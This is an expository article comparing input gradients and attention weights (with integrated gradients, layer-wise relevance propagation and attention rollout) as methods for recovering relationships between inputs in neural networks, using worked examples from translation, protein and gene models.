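# Input gradients and attention weights as ways to recover relationships between inputs

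## Relationships between inputs and the two ways of reading them from a network

Input gradients and attention weights are two quantities that researchers extract from a trained neural network to find out which of its inputs are related. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of parameters, and training adjusts them so that the function predicts well on examples. Good prediction often requires information about which parts of the input belong together, such as which English word a French word translates, which two amino acids of a protein touch when the chain folds, or which gene switches another one on or off. The training data usually doesn't label these pairs, so it would be useful to recover them from the network. Input gradients are the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. Attention weights are numbers between 0 and 1 that many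 networks compute on the way to their output. Both can be used to rank pairs by a pair score, which is a number for two inputs, or for an input and an output position.

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) trained a network to translate English into French. Before each French word, the network computes a weight for every English word. The weights add up to 1, and the network uses them to average its internal representations of the English words. It then uses that average to help choose the French word. In one example, "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne". The weight falls mainly on "Area" for "zone", then on "Economic" for "économique" and "European" for "européenne". In another, "the man" becomes "l' homme", and "l'" has weight on both "the" and "man". The weight on "man" makes sense because the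 form of the French article depends on the noun after it, but it also shows that a large weight doesn't necessarily mean that one word translates the other.

The same network has a row of derivatives for "zone". Take the probability of "zone" as the next word, and work out how fast it changes as one nudges the numbers that represent "European", "Economic" and "Area" in turn. Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, aligned words this way. Side by side, the two rows might look like this (the numbers are illustrative, since Bahdanau and colleagues show their weights only as shades of grey):

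| Score for the French word "zone" | European | Economic | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Derivative-based score | −0.2 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

The entries of an attention row are never negative and always sum to 1, whereas those of a derivative row can be positive or negative and have no fixed sum. In this example, "Area" ranks highest in both rows, but the two rankings can differ.

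Ding and colleagues point out that the network computes its attention weights before it picks the French word. Suppose two possible translations are identical up to one word, and the two candidates for that word come from different English words. Both candidates have the same attention weights, which can't be the right alignment for both. A derivative is taken of a particular word's probability, so it changes with the candidate. *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation* (2020) makes the same objection to attention weights in a later type of network. The argument is good in principle, but it doesn't settle which score works better. Ding and colleagues' derivatives matched human alignments better than attention did after smoothing, but without smoothing they did worse than attention in two of the three kinds of network tested.

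### Derivatives of a network's output

The derivative of f at x is the rate at which f(x) changes as x changes. A network has many inputs, so each output has a partial derivative with respect to each input, with the other inputs held fixed. The Jacobian is the table of these partial derivatives for all outputs and inputs. The derivative row for "zone" comes from one row of a Jacobian.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) explains why a derivative can measure importance by starting from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, and the size of wᵢ is a natural measure of how much input i matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near any particular input it can be approximated by a linear function whose coefficients are the derivatives at that point. Simonyan and colleagues ranked the pixels of a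 photograph by the size of these derivatives, so the highest-ranked pixels are those where a small change affects the score most. The size of the derivative, used this way, is called saliency.

Input gradients take little computation. Backpropagation applies the chain rule backwards from the output through the network, and a single pass gives the derivatives of one output with respect to all inputs. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the parameters, but here the parameters stay fixed.

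Words need an extra step because a network represents each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding. The derivative with respect to a word is therefore also a list, and one must choose how to reduce it to a single number. One can take the list's overall size, or multiply each entry by the matching entry of the embedding and add up the products (gradient times input). *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) still uses both options for translation models, alongside attention.

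The straight line is accurate only near the input where the derivative is taken. If the probability of "zone" is already almost 1, the curve has flattened out and every derivative can be close to zero, even though "Area" is the reason the probability is so high. Partly for this reason, Ding and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings and averaged the results.

### What an attention layer computes

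Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the Transformer, a network built around attention layers. Every position in a sequence has a vector, and the layer multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value vector. The query at position i and the key at position j determine how much weight j gets in the average for i. The value vector is what j then contributes to that average. With qᵢ, kⱼ and vⱼ for the three vectors and d for the length of a query or key, the weight αᵢⱼ and the output cᵢ are

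αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d),  cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

The left-hand expression is the softmax function. It turns any list of scores into positive shares that sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The division by √d keeps the scores moderate. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that for long vectors the dot products grow so large that softmax ends up where its derivatives are tiny, which would make training harder. (Bahdanau and colleagues had computed the scores with a small network of their own instead of a dot product, but the softmax and the weighted average are the same.)

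A layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices and so its own attention weights. The original Transformer had eight heads per layer. The layer joins the heads' outputs and multiplies them by another learned matrix. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The attention step and the feed-forward step each have a skip connection, which adds the step's input to its output, so a position's own information carries forward even where attention puts all its weight on other positions.

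Kinds of attention also differ in where the queries, keys and values come from. In encoder-decoder attention, the queries come from the translation so far, and the keys and values come from the source sentence. This kind resembles a word alignment. In self-attention, all three come from the same sequence, so the weights connect a sentence's words, or a protein's amino acids, with each other. The original Transformer used six layers to process the source sentence and six to produce the translation. With eight heads per layer, the single word "zone" has 6 × 8 = 48 rows of encoder-decoder attention weights, not counting self-attention. The attention row in the table above therefore depends on which layer and head are chosen, or on how they are averaged.

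A second problem is that by the later layers, the vector at the position of "Area" already contains information from "European" and "Economic", because earlier layers mixed them in. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, therefore argue that attention weights describe one point in the computation, whereas gradient methods typically cover the whole path from input embedding to output. Attention rollout addresses this by multiplying the attention matrices across layers, but *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) notes that it still overlooks the nonlinear processing between and after the attention layers, which the gradient includes. Attention weights also have no sign, so they cannot separate words that push the prediction up from words that push it down. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets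 Post-hoc Interpretability*, give the example of a film review in which averaged attention picks out "popular" as the most important word, while the gradient scores do not.

### Three things called a relationship

Researchers use "relationship" to mean at least three different things. The function y = x₁·x₂ + x₃ is enough to distinguish them.

*Dependence* means that an output at one position changes when an input at another changes. First derivatives measure it, here ∂y/∂x₁ = x₂, ∂y/∂x₂ = x₁ and ∂y/∂x₃ = 1. In translation, dependence connects a French word with an English one. Some networks, such as protein models that predict the amino acid at each place in the chain, have an output for every input position. In these networks, the dependence of output i on input j can also serve as a score for the pair of positions i and j.

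*Joint action* means that the effect of one input on an output depends on the value of another input. The mixed second derivative measures this. Differentiating y by x₁ and then by x₂ gives 1, and the mixed derivative for any pair that includes x₃ is 0.

Two inputs can interact even where both of their first derivatives are zero. At x₁ = x₂ = 0, the first derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are both 0, but the mixed derivative is 1. Raising either input alone from 0 to 1 leaves y unchanged, while raising both increases y by 1. A ranking by first derivatives at this point puts x₃ first and x₁ and x₂ tied for last, although x₁ and x₂ are the only inputs that interact.

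*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) shows the same thing in real networks. It compares two networks on the sentence "this movie was not bad". A pretrained Transformer rated the sentence positive with 98.2% confidence, and the paper's second-derivative score gave "not" and "bad" a positive joint effect. A simpler network rated it negative with 97.6% confidence and had mostly negative joint effects, such as that of "movie" and "bad". Word-by-word importance scores would not show how the words combine.

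Second derivatives have practical problems too. Many networks consist of piecewise linear functions, whose second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so Janizek and colleagues had to substitute a smooth approximation before differentiating. Second derivatives are also zero at inputs where the output has levelled off, so Janizek and colleagues averaged them along a path from a neutral baseline to the input.

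*A link in the world* is a fact about something other than the network, such as a bilingual reader's judgment that "zone" translates "Area", two amino acids sitting next to each other in the folded protein, or a gene's product regulating another gene. Most comparisons of attention with gradients compute dependence and then score the resulting ranking against such links. This works only if the network uses those links to make its predictions, and it may not. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that even a network with 100% accuracy on a dataset may have learned associations other than the ones that generated the labels.

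A derivative describes how a small intervention on an input would change the network's output, which may differ from how an intervention on the gene would change the cell. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish auditing a model from learning about the phenomenon behind the data. They argue that, without further assumptions, interpreting a model can reveal only associations in the phenomenon, not causal effects. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make a similar argument about gradient methods.

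### Agreement, recovery and faithfulness

Pair scores can be evaluated in three ways that are easy to confuse. *Agreement* is how similarly two methods rank pairs, whether or not either ranking is right. *Recovery* is how well one method's ranking matches relationships that people have established independently of the network. *Faithfulness* is whether a score reflects what the network's output depends on, rather than what is true in the world.

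Two methods can recover the same number of true pairs even when their lists have little overlap. Suppose there are ten true pairs, and each method's top ten contains five of them, but a different five. Both methods recover half of the true pairs, and if their wrong pairs also differ, the two lists have nothing in common. Two methods can also produce identical lists in which every pair is wrong.

The gap between faithfulness and recovery is less obvious, and Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) demonstrate it most clearly in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They used real gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise, so they knew which genes were causal. Then they fitted a sparse linear model and ranked the genes by two versions of the Shapley value, which divides a prediction among the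 inputs by averaging what each adds when they are introduced one by one, in every possible order. The interventional version breaks the correlations between inputs, so an input that the model ignores gets no credit. For a linear model, it equals the derivative times the input's distance from its mean, which is closely related to gradient times input. The observational version keeps the correlations, so a gene that the model ignores can get credit if it is correlated with one that the model uses.

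The observational ranking recovered more of the causal genes at every position in the list, even though it was less faithful to the model. This is because a sparse model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, and a dropped gene may be the cause. On a model of loan defaults, the interventional ranking did better. When Chen and colleagues reset each applicant's top-ranked features to their average values, the model's predicted risk fell far more with the interventional ranking than with the observational one. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) takes reliance on the data further, with a method that estimates importance from only the data and the predictions, without access to the model.

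A benchmark of human alignments measures recovery rather than faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human-made correct answers should play no part in testing faithfulness, since a good explanation has to work for the network's mistakes as well. If a network produces a French word because of the wrong English word, a faithful method will score that English word highest, and the benchmark will count this as an error.

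Agreement between attention weights and input gradients can't replace a test of faithfulness, although researchers have used it as one. Lopardo and colleagues recount that Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that faithful attention weights ought to correlate with gradient-based importance, and concluded from the weak correlations they found that attention does not explain predictions. Their conclusion depends on taking the gradient as the standard. Importance scores that don't use attention also disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

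Researchers cannot measure faithfulness directly, so they use proxies, such as deleting the top-ranked inputs to see whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that such proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary with the task and the model.

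## Ranking pairs by input gradients

To rank pairs by input gradients, one chooses an output of the network, differentiates it with respect to every input vector, reduces each vector of derivatives to a single number, averages these numbers over examples, and sorts the averages. Every step before the sorting involves a choice, and different choices can produce quite different rankings from the same network.

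### From derivatives to a sorted list

For the French word "zone", the output could be the word's probability p, log p, or the logit, which is the raw score that the final softmax turns into a probability. The derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p, so p and log p rank the English words identically within one prediction. Their rankings can differ when one pools many predictions, because the logarithm gives more weight to French words with a low probability. The logit can give a different order even within one prediction, because an English word that raises the logits of all French candidates equally has a large derivative for the logit of "zone" but a zero derivative for its probability. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) studied how names affect a sentiment classifier and scored the difference between its positive and negative outputs, which removes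 such shared effects.

Lopardo and colleagues compare four ways to reduce a word's list of derivatives to one number: the mean of its entries, the L1 norm (the sum of their absolute values), the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares), and the dot product with the embedding, which is gradient times input. With made-up embeddings of only two entries, three words could score as follows:

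| Word | Derivatives | Embedding | Mean | L1 norm | L2 norm | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, −3) | (1, 1) | 0 | 6 | 4.24 | 0 |
| B | (4, 0) | (0.5, 2) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| C | (2.5, 2.5) | (−1, −1) | 2.5 | 5 | 3.54 | −5 |

The mean puts C first. Both norms put A first but disagree about B and C. The dot product puts B first, but its absolute value puts C first. The mean is the hardest to defend, because A's large derivatives happen to cancel, and there is usually no reason why the entries of an embedding should cancel. The norms lose the sign. In Lopardo and colleagues' film review, all the gradient scores picked out "questionable", but only gradient times input showed a negative contribution.

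Sometimes the output is a list as well. A protein model might output 20 scores at position i, one for each amino acid, and take 20 numbers as input at position j. The derivatives for this pair of positions form a 20 × 20 table. The usual way to reduce the table to one score is the Frobenius norm, which is the L2 norm applied to a table (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). The score for output i and input j generally differs from the score for output j and input i. If the relationship has no direction, as with two amino acids that touch, one can average the two scores.

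The ranking can depend on whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging over examples. Suppose pair A has a derivative of +2 in one example and −2 in another, while pair B has +0.5 in both. Averaging the absolute values gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 0.5. Averaging first and then taking the absolute value gives A a score of 0 and leaves B at 0.5. This can easily happen with real relationships. In y = x₁·x₂, the derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, so if x₂ is positive as often as it is negative, the signed average for x₁ can be zero even though y depends on x₁ in almost every example. Averaging absolute values avoids this, but it keeps noise that would cancel out in a signed average.

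### Sensitivity and contribution

Saliency measures sensitivity, or how much the output would change if the input changed a little. Gradient times input estimates how much the input contributed to the output it has now. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two investments that grow to a total of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ in ten years. Someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so saliency ranks the second investment higher, which is the right order for deciding where the next dollar should go. Gradient times input gives $105,000 and $10,000, which is the right order for working out where the money came from. (The vocabulary varies. Bastings and Filippova use "saliency" for contribution and call the plain derivative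 sensitivity.)

Saliency also depends on units. Recording the first investment in thousands of dollars raises its derivative from 1.05 to 1,050 and moves it to the top of the saliency ranking, even though the amount invested is the same. Gradient times input stays at $105,000. This independence from units is an advantage when inputs have very different scales, as measurements of gene activity can. However, gradient times input depends on where zero is. Zero dollars is a meaningful comparison, but an embedding of all zeros usually corresponds to no word.

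### Saturation and integrated gradients

The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. Take f = σ(10x₁ − 5) + 0.5x₂ at the point x₁ = x₂ = 1. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 increases the output by 0.987, while raising x₂ from 0 to 1 increases it by 0.5. But the sigmoid is nearly flat at x₁ = 1, so the derivative with respect to x₁ is only 0.066, against 0.5 for x₂. Since both inputs equal 1, gradient times input gives the same two numbers as saliency, and both methods rank the less important input first, a problem called saturation.

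The effect of saturation on the ranking depends on where it occurs. A sigmoid at the end of a network multiplies the derivatives of all inputs by the same factor, so it leaves their order within one prediction unchanged. It does change the order after averaging over predictions, because the network's most confident predictions contribute almost nothing to the average. A flat region inside the network, as in the example, can change the order within a single prediction.

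Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. One picks a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information, moves in a straight line from x′ to the actual input x, and averages the derivative along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the path travelled. As *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) points out, saliency uses only the derivative at α = 1, the end of the path, where the output may already be flat. With a baseline of zero, the example above gets scores of 0.987 and 0.5, which is the right order. The scores also add up to f(x) − f(x′), here 1.487, a property called completeness that holds for any baseline. In practice, one replaces the integral with an average over points on the path, and Sundararajan and colleagues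 give a range of 20 to 300 gradient computations.

The choice of baseline can hide important inputs. Common baselines are a black image for photographs and a zero embedding or a row of mask symbols for text. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the network's output at the baseline is close to zero. But because of the factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′), an input that equals its baseline value always scores zero, however much the output depends on it, so a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero.

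The straight-line path is also a choice. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths satisfy completeness too, though they may give different scores to inputs that play identical roles. Completeness doesn't determine how to divide credit among the inputs. For f = min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients credits x₁ with the whole change, whereas the Shapley value credits each input with half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two "somewhat subjective".

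### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output's value instead of its derivative. It moves backwards through the network and, at each layer, divides the value among that layer's inputs in proportion to what each of them contributed. In a linear layer, input i contributes xᵢwᵢⱼ to unit j, where wᵢⱼ is a weight. If unit j has already received relevance Rⱼ from the layers above, the relevance of input i is

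Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Despite its different starting point, LRP often gives the same scores as gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues proved that a common version of LRP equals gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They also proved that in a linear model, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP and setting one input to zero all give the same scores if the baseline is zero.

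The methods give different results when inputs multiply each other. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the function x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4 to show that LRP's results can depend on the order of multiplication. The table adds the other methods' results for the same example.

| Method | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
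| Saliency | 12 | 8 | 6 | 26 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| LRP, computed as (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| LRP, computed as x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Setting the input to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

The output is 24, so gradient times input counts it three times. LRP's scores add up to the output, but whether x₃ or x₁ ranks first depends on where the brackets are, although the function is the same. You and colleagues found the same problem in trained networks. They built two versions of a small attention network without a softmax, which computed the same function of handwritten digits but multiplied the matrices in a different order. The LRP scores of the two versions correlated at only 0.79. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both, as it must, but these correlated at −0.37 with the effect of deleting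 each pixel. LRP's correlation with deletion was close to zero in both versions. A method can therefore satisfy a sensible mathematical requirement and still predict poorly what happens when an input is missing.

### Holding the attention weights constant

An attention layer contains this kind of product. Its output is the weighted average cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ, and an input can affect both the attention weights αᵢⱼ and the value vectors vⱼ. One can let the derivatives pass through the softmax to the queries and keys, or treat the attention weights as constants and differentiate only through the value vectors. Treating the weights as constants takes one extra call per layer in code, to stop the gradient at the weights. An input that acts only by redirecting attention to another position then gets a score of zero from that layer.

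Ali and colleagues argued for treating attention weights as constants because gradient times input does not preserve the total score as it passes backwards through a Transformer. Both attention and layer normalisation cause this. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a set of numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling all the numbers barely changes the result. The derivative in the direction of the input is therefore almost zero, and so is the sum of the gradient-times-input scores. To fix this, Ali and colleagues treated the standard deviation as a constant too.

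They tested each change separately. On SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, they started with a blank sentence, restored words from the highest score to the lowest, and tracked the probability of the correct class. Higher values are better:

| Version of gradient times input | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.847 | 0.920 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.855 | 0.911 |
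| Constant standard deviation in layer normalisation | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| Both constant | 0.908 | 0.939 |

Most of the improvement came from layer normalisation. Constant attention weights helped slightly on SST-2 but, when used alone, made results somewhat worse on IMDB's longer reviews.

You and colleagues tested more directly which option better approximates deleting an input. They fine-tuned BERT, a 12-layer Transformer, on two sets of film reviews, SST and IMDB, and masked one word at a time to see how much the output changed. They then compared these changes with the scores from two versions of LRP. Ali and colleagues' version treats attention weights as constant, while AttnLRP, from 2024, also passes relevance through the softmax. On SST, constant weights had a correlation of 0.52 with the deletion effects, against 0.22 for AttnLRP. On IMDB, the two were almost equal (0.26 against 0.25).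 Integrated gradients did worse than either, at −0.05 on SST and 0.00 on IMDB. When You and colleagues switched to constant weights in only some layers, the middle and later layers accounted for most of the gain. They suggest that the softmax rule fails partly because it is a linear approximation around the current weights, and deleting a word is a large change.

This result has two limitations. AttnLRP divides relevance equally between the two factors of a product, unlike the ordinary chain rule, so the experiment doesn't strictly compare gradients with and without the softmax. The ranking of the two versions also depends on the test. You et al. removed words cumulatively, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the gap between the two curves. AttnLRP did slightly better on SST (0.83 against 0.79), and constant weights did better on IMDB (6.75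 against 6.36). The single-word deletion scores did worse than both versions on both datasets, probably because they miss the combined effects of words.

Evidence from images also favours holding the attention weights constant. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compared the two options in a vision Transformer on 565 test images. In every configuration, differentiating through the whole attention block made the scores worse at locating the object and no more faithful.

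### Substitutions instead of derivatives

Words and amino acids are discrete, so they can't be changed slightly in the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. A derivative with respect to an embedding describes the effect of moving to a nearby point, which usually isn't the embedding of any symbol, so one has to extrapolate to estimate the effect of replacing one symbol with another. If symbols a and b have embeddings eₐ and e_b, the estimated effect of replacing a with b is the dot product of the derivative with (e_b − eₐ). The alternative is to make the replacement, run the network again and record the change in its output. The categorical Jacobian, which researchers use on protein models, consists of changes measured this way.

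Whether gradients or substitutions take less compute depends on how many outputs are needed. In a protein of 100 amino acids, each can be replaced with 19 others. For a single output, the gradient takes one backward pass, while trying every substitution takes 1,900 forward passes plus one for the original sequence. But a forward pass yields the outputs at all positions, whereas a backward pass yields the derivatives of only one output. If the model has 20 scores at each position, the full Jacobian takes 2,000 backward passes, while the full table of substitutions still takes 1,901 forward passes. The gradient therefore loses its speed advantage when the goal is to rank all pairs. Integrated gradients multiplies the number of backward passes by the number of points on the path. Deleting each amino acid in turn instead of substituting it takes only 101 forward passes.

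For a single output, using the gradient is much faster. *Conditionally Site-Independent Neural Evolution of Antibody Sequences* (2026) steered simulated mutations with a second network that scores antibodies against the virus SARS-CoV-1. Estimating the effect of every mutation from one gradient was 488 to 928 times faster than scoring every mutant, and the antibodies improved by similar amounts with either method. With 15 antibodies per condition, the comparison could have missed a modest difference. It also shows that the gradient was good enough for steering, but not that it ranked the individual mutations correctly.

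Substitutions and deletions are imperfect measures too. Bastings and Filippova warn that an altered sentence may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may drop for that reason alone. Deletion also misses redundancy. If either of two words is enough for a prediction, deleting one at a time leaves the output unchanged, and both score zero. Ancona and colleagues saw a similar problem when removing pixels from an image of a handwritten zero. Following the ranking by individual deletion had the larger effect at first, but after about 20 removals the ranking by integrated gradients overtook it. Many of the pixels that integrated gradients highlighted were in the empty middle of the digit, where a single pixel matters little but a group matters a lot.

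One can find such joint effects by changing two inputs together and subtracting their separate effects: f(both changed) − f(only the first changed) − f(only the second changed) + f(neither changed). The mixed second derivative is the version of this for very small changes. Janizek and colleagues use an averaged form of this derivative in a method called Integrated Hessians. The method treats the integrated-gradients score of one input as a function and applies integrated gradients to it, which gives a score for each pair of inputs. This takes more computation than integrated gradients because it needs a row of second derivatives for every input at many points along the path.

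### Disagreement among gradient methods

In *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation*, Rahman, Shuva and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict children's cognitive test scores from brain scans, then scored the inputs with integrated gradients, gradient times input and raw saliency. The sizes of the scores from the first two methods correlated at 0.96 or above. Raw saliency had negligible or negative correlations with both, such as −0.35 with integrated gradients for crystallised cognition (roughly, accumulated knowledge).

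The formulas explain much of this. Rahman and colleagues used a baseline of zero, so integrated gradients multiplies each input by its average derivative along the path, while gradient times input multiplies it by its derivative at the end of the path. The two differ only to the extent that the derivative changes along the path, so they are identical in a linear model. Saliency does not multiply by the input.

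The order of averaging probably widened the gap. Rahman and colleagues averaged the signed scores over participants before taking absolute values, which, as they note, lets positive and negative scores cancel. They had also standardised the continuous measurements to have an average of zero in the training data. In a linear model where measurement j has weight wⱼ, its average saliency is wⱼ, but its average gradient times input is wⱼ multiplied by the average of xⱼ, which is close to zero for every measurement. The ranking would then depend largely on how the test participants happened to differ from the training group, and a measurement with a large weight could end up near the bottom. Their networks are not linear, so this can't be the full explanation, but averaging absolute values would have avoided the problem.

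The correlation of 0.96 is therefore weak evidence that either method is right, and Rahman and colleagues don't treat it as validation. They do, however, average the three methods with equal weight to get one score. Since gradient times input and one of the other methods are nearly the same here, that score mostly reflects those two.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input don't always agree so closely. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* fed each method's scores into the attention layers of a smaller translation network and measured how well it then reproduced the original network's translations. Integrated gradients generally helped more than saliency, and saliency helped more than gradient times input. Attention weights did better than all three, though a test that inserts scores into attention layers may favour them. In large language models,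 the ranking of saliency-type scores and gradient times input can depend on the task. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested faithfulness by masking words in the input of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The plain gradient scored −3.27 against 29.15 for gradient times input on reading comprehension, but 10.80 against 8.69 on factual recall.

Methods can also be equally faithful and still highlight different inputs. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applied the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT (a faster approximation of integrated gradients) to networks that plan delivery routes. It measured how often disturbing the highest-scoring stop changed the network's decision. The three methods' average rates were within 0.02 of each other, but the methods did not all rank the same kind of feature highest.

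## Ranking pairs by attention weights

Attention weights can be obtained without differentiation, but a ranking needs one number per pair of positions, and BERT gives 144 for each ordered pair because it has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers.

### From attention matrices to one score

The choice of layer alone can reverse a result. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer Transformer to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural after a phrase such as "the key to the cabinets". The classifier uses the vector of one extra summary position, so they took the attention weights from that position to the words. They replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measured how much the prediction changed. The rank correlation between the weights and these changes was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29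 in the last. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) points out that using the last layer, as many people do because it is closest to the output, ignores how earlier layers have moved information around.

Heads within a network differ just as much. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) shows a language model using a match report to answer a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head has high weights on the distances 27, 21 and 25 in the report, all of which appear in the answer. Two others have their high weights on seemingly unrelated parts of the report.

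One can rank pairs by the mean or the maximum of their weights over heads. Suppose pair A has a weight of 0.8 in one of 12 heads and 0.01 in the other 11, while pair B has 0.2 in all 12. The mean ranks B higher (0.2 against 0.08), while the maximum ranks A higher (0.8 against 0.2). *There is More to Attention* (2025) describes the mean as emphasising overall activity and the maximum as highlighting the heads with the strongest responses. Heads with flat weights dilute the strong ones in a mean, whereas a single odd head is enough to put a pair at the top when using the maximum.

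In self-attention, the weight from position i to position j usually differs from the weight from j to i. If the relationship has no direction, one can average the two, as with derivatives. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) does this. In a network that reads from left to right, each position has weights only on itself and earlier positions, so one of the two weights is always zero, and averaging halves every score without changing the order. A large weight from i to j means that information moves from j to i, which matters if the relationship has a direction.

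Weights from different rows are not strictly comparable either. Each row sums to 1, so a weight of 0.1 is below average in a row of five positions and 50 times the average in a row of 500. Pooling pairs from texts of different lengths therefore favours short texts, unless one first multiplies each weight by the length of its row.

For translation, encoder-decoder attention is the obvious choice, but each row of weights could be assigned to either of two output words, because at each step the network takes the last word it produced as input and predicts the next. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, give a German–English example in which the last word produced is "a" and the next is "student". In the earlier layers the weight falls on "ein", and in the later layers on "Schüler". Using the same weights, they compared both assignments against human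 alignments and found that the best layer had an alignment error rate of 47.7% when they assigned each row to the next word and 29.8% when they assigned it to the last word produced.

Most current language models have no separate encoder, so self-attention has to connect the two texts. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, score a document d for a question q by the weight that runs from the question's tokens (words or pieces of words) to the document's tokens:

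s(q, d) = (1/|q|) Σᵢ∈q Σⱼ∈d αᵢⱼ

Here |q| is the number of tokens in the question. The sum over j gives longer documents an advantage, which a mean over j would remove. *Re³Rank* (2026) builds on the same kind of score.

Averaging attention weights over examples is simple if each position always means the same thing, as when gene 17 is always input 17. In text, position 17 holds a different word in each sentence, so one has to average by word pair, by grammatical relation or by distance.

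### Attention rollout and attention flow

Attention rollout combines the layers by following information back to the inputs. Because of the skip connection, if V holds the vectors at all positions and A is the attention matrix, the new vectors are roughly V + AV = (A + I)V, where the identity matrix I has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The method has three steps:

1. In each layer, average the attention matrices over heads.
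2. Replace each average A with 0.5A + 0.5I, so that the rows still sum to 1.
3. Multiply the resulting matrices, with later layers on the left.

Here is an example with two layers and three tokens. Each entry lists the weights on tokens 1, 2 and 3.

| From token | Attention, layer 1 | Attention, layer 2 | Layer 1 after step 2 | Layer 2 after step 2 | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
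| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 0.625, 0.375, 0 |
| 3 | 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 0, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.1, 0, 0.9 | 0, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.26, 0.20, 0.54 |

In layer 2, token 3 has a weight of 0.8 on token 2 and none on token 1. But the vector at token 2 already contains information from token 1 because of layer 1. Rollout adds up the contributions of all paths from token 3 back to token 1. The path through token 2 contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, and the path that stays at token 3 and then moves to token 1 contributes 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The total of 0.26 ranks token 1 above token 2, the reverse of their order in the last layer.

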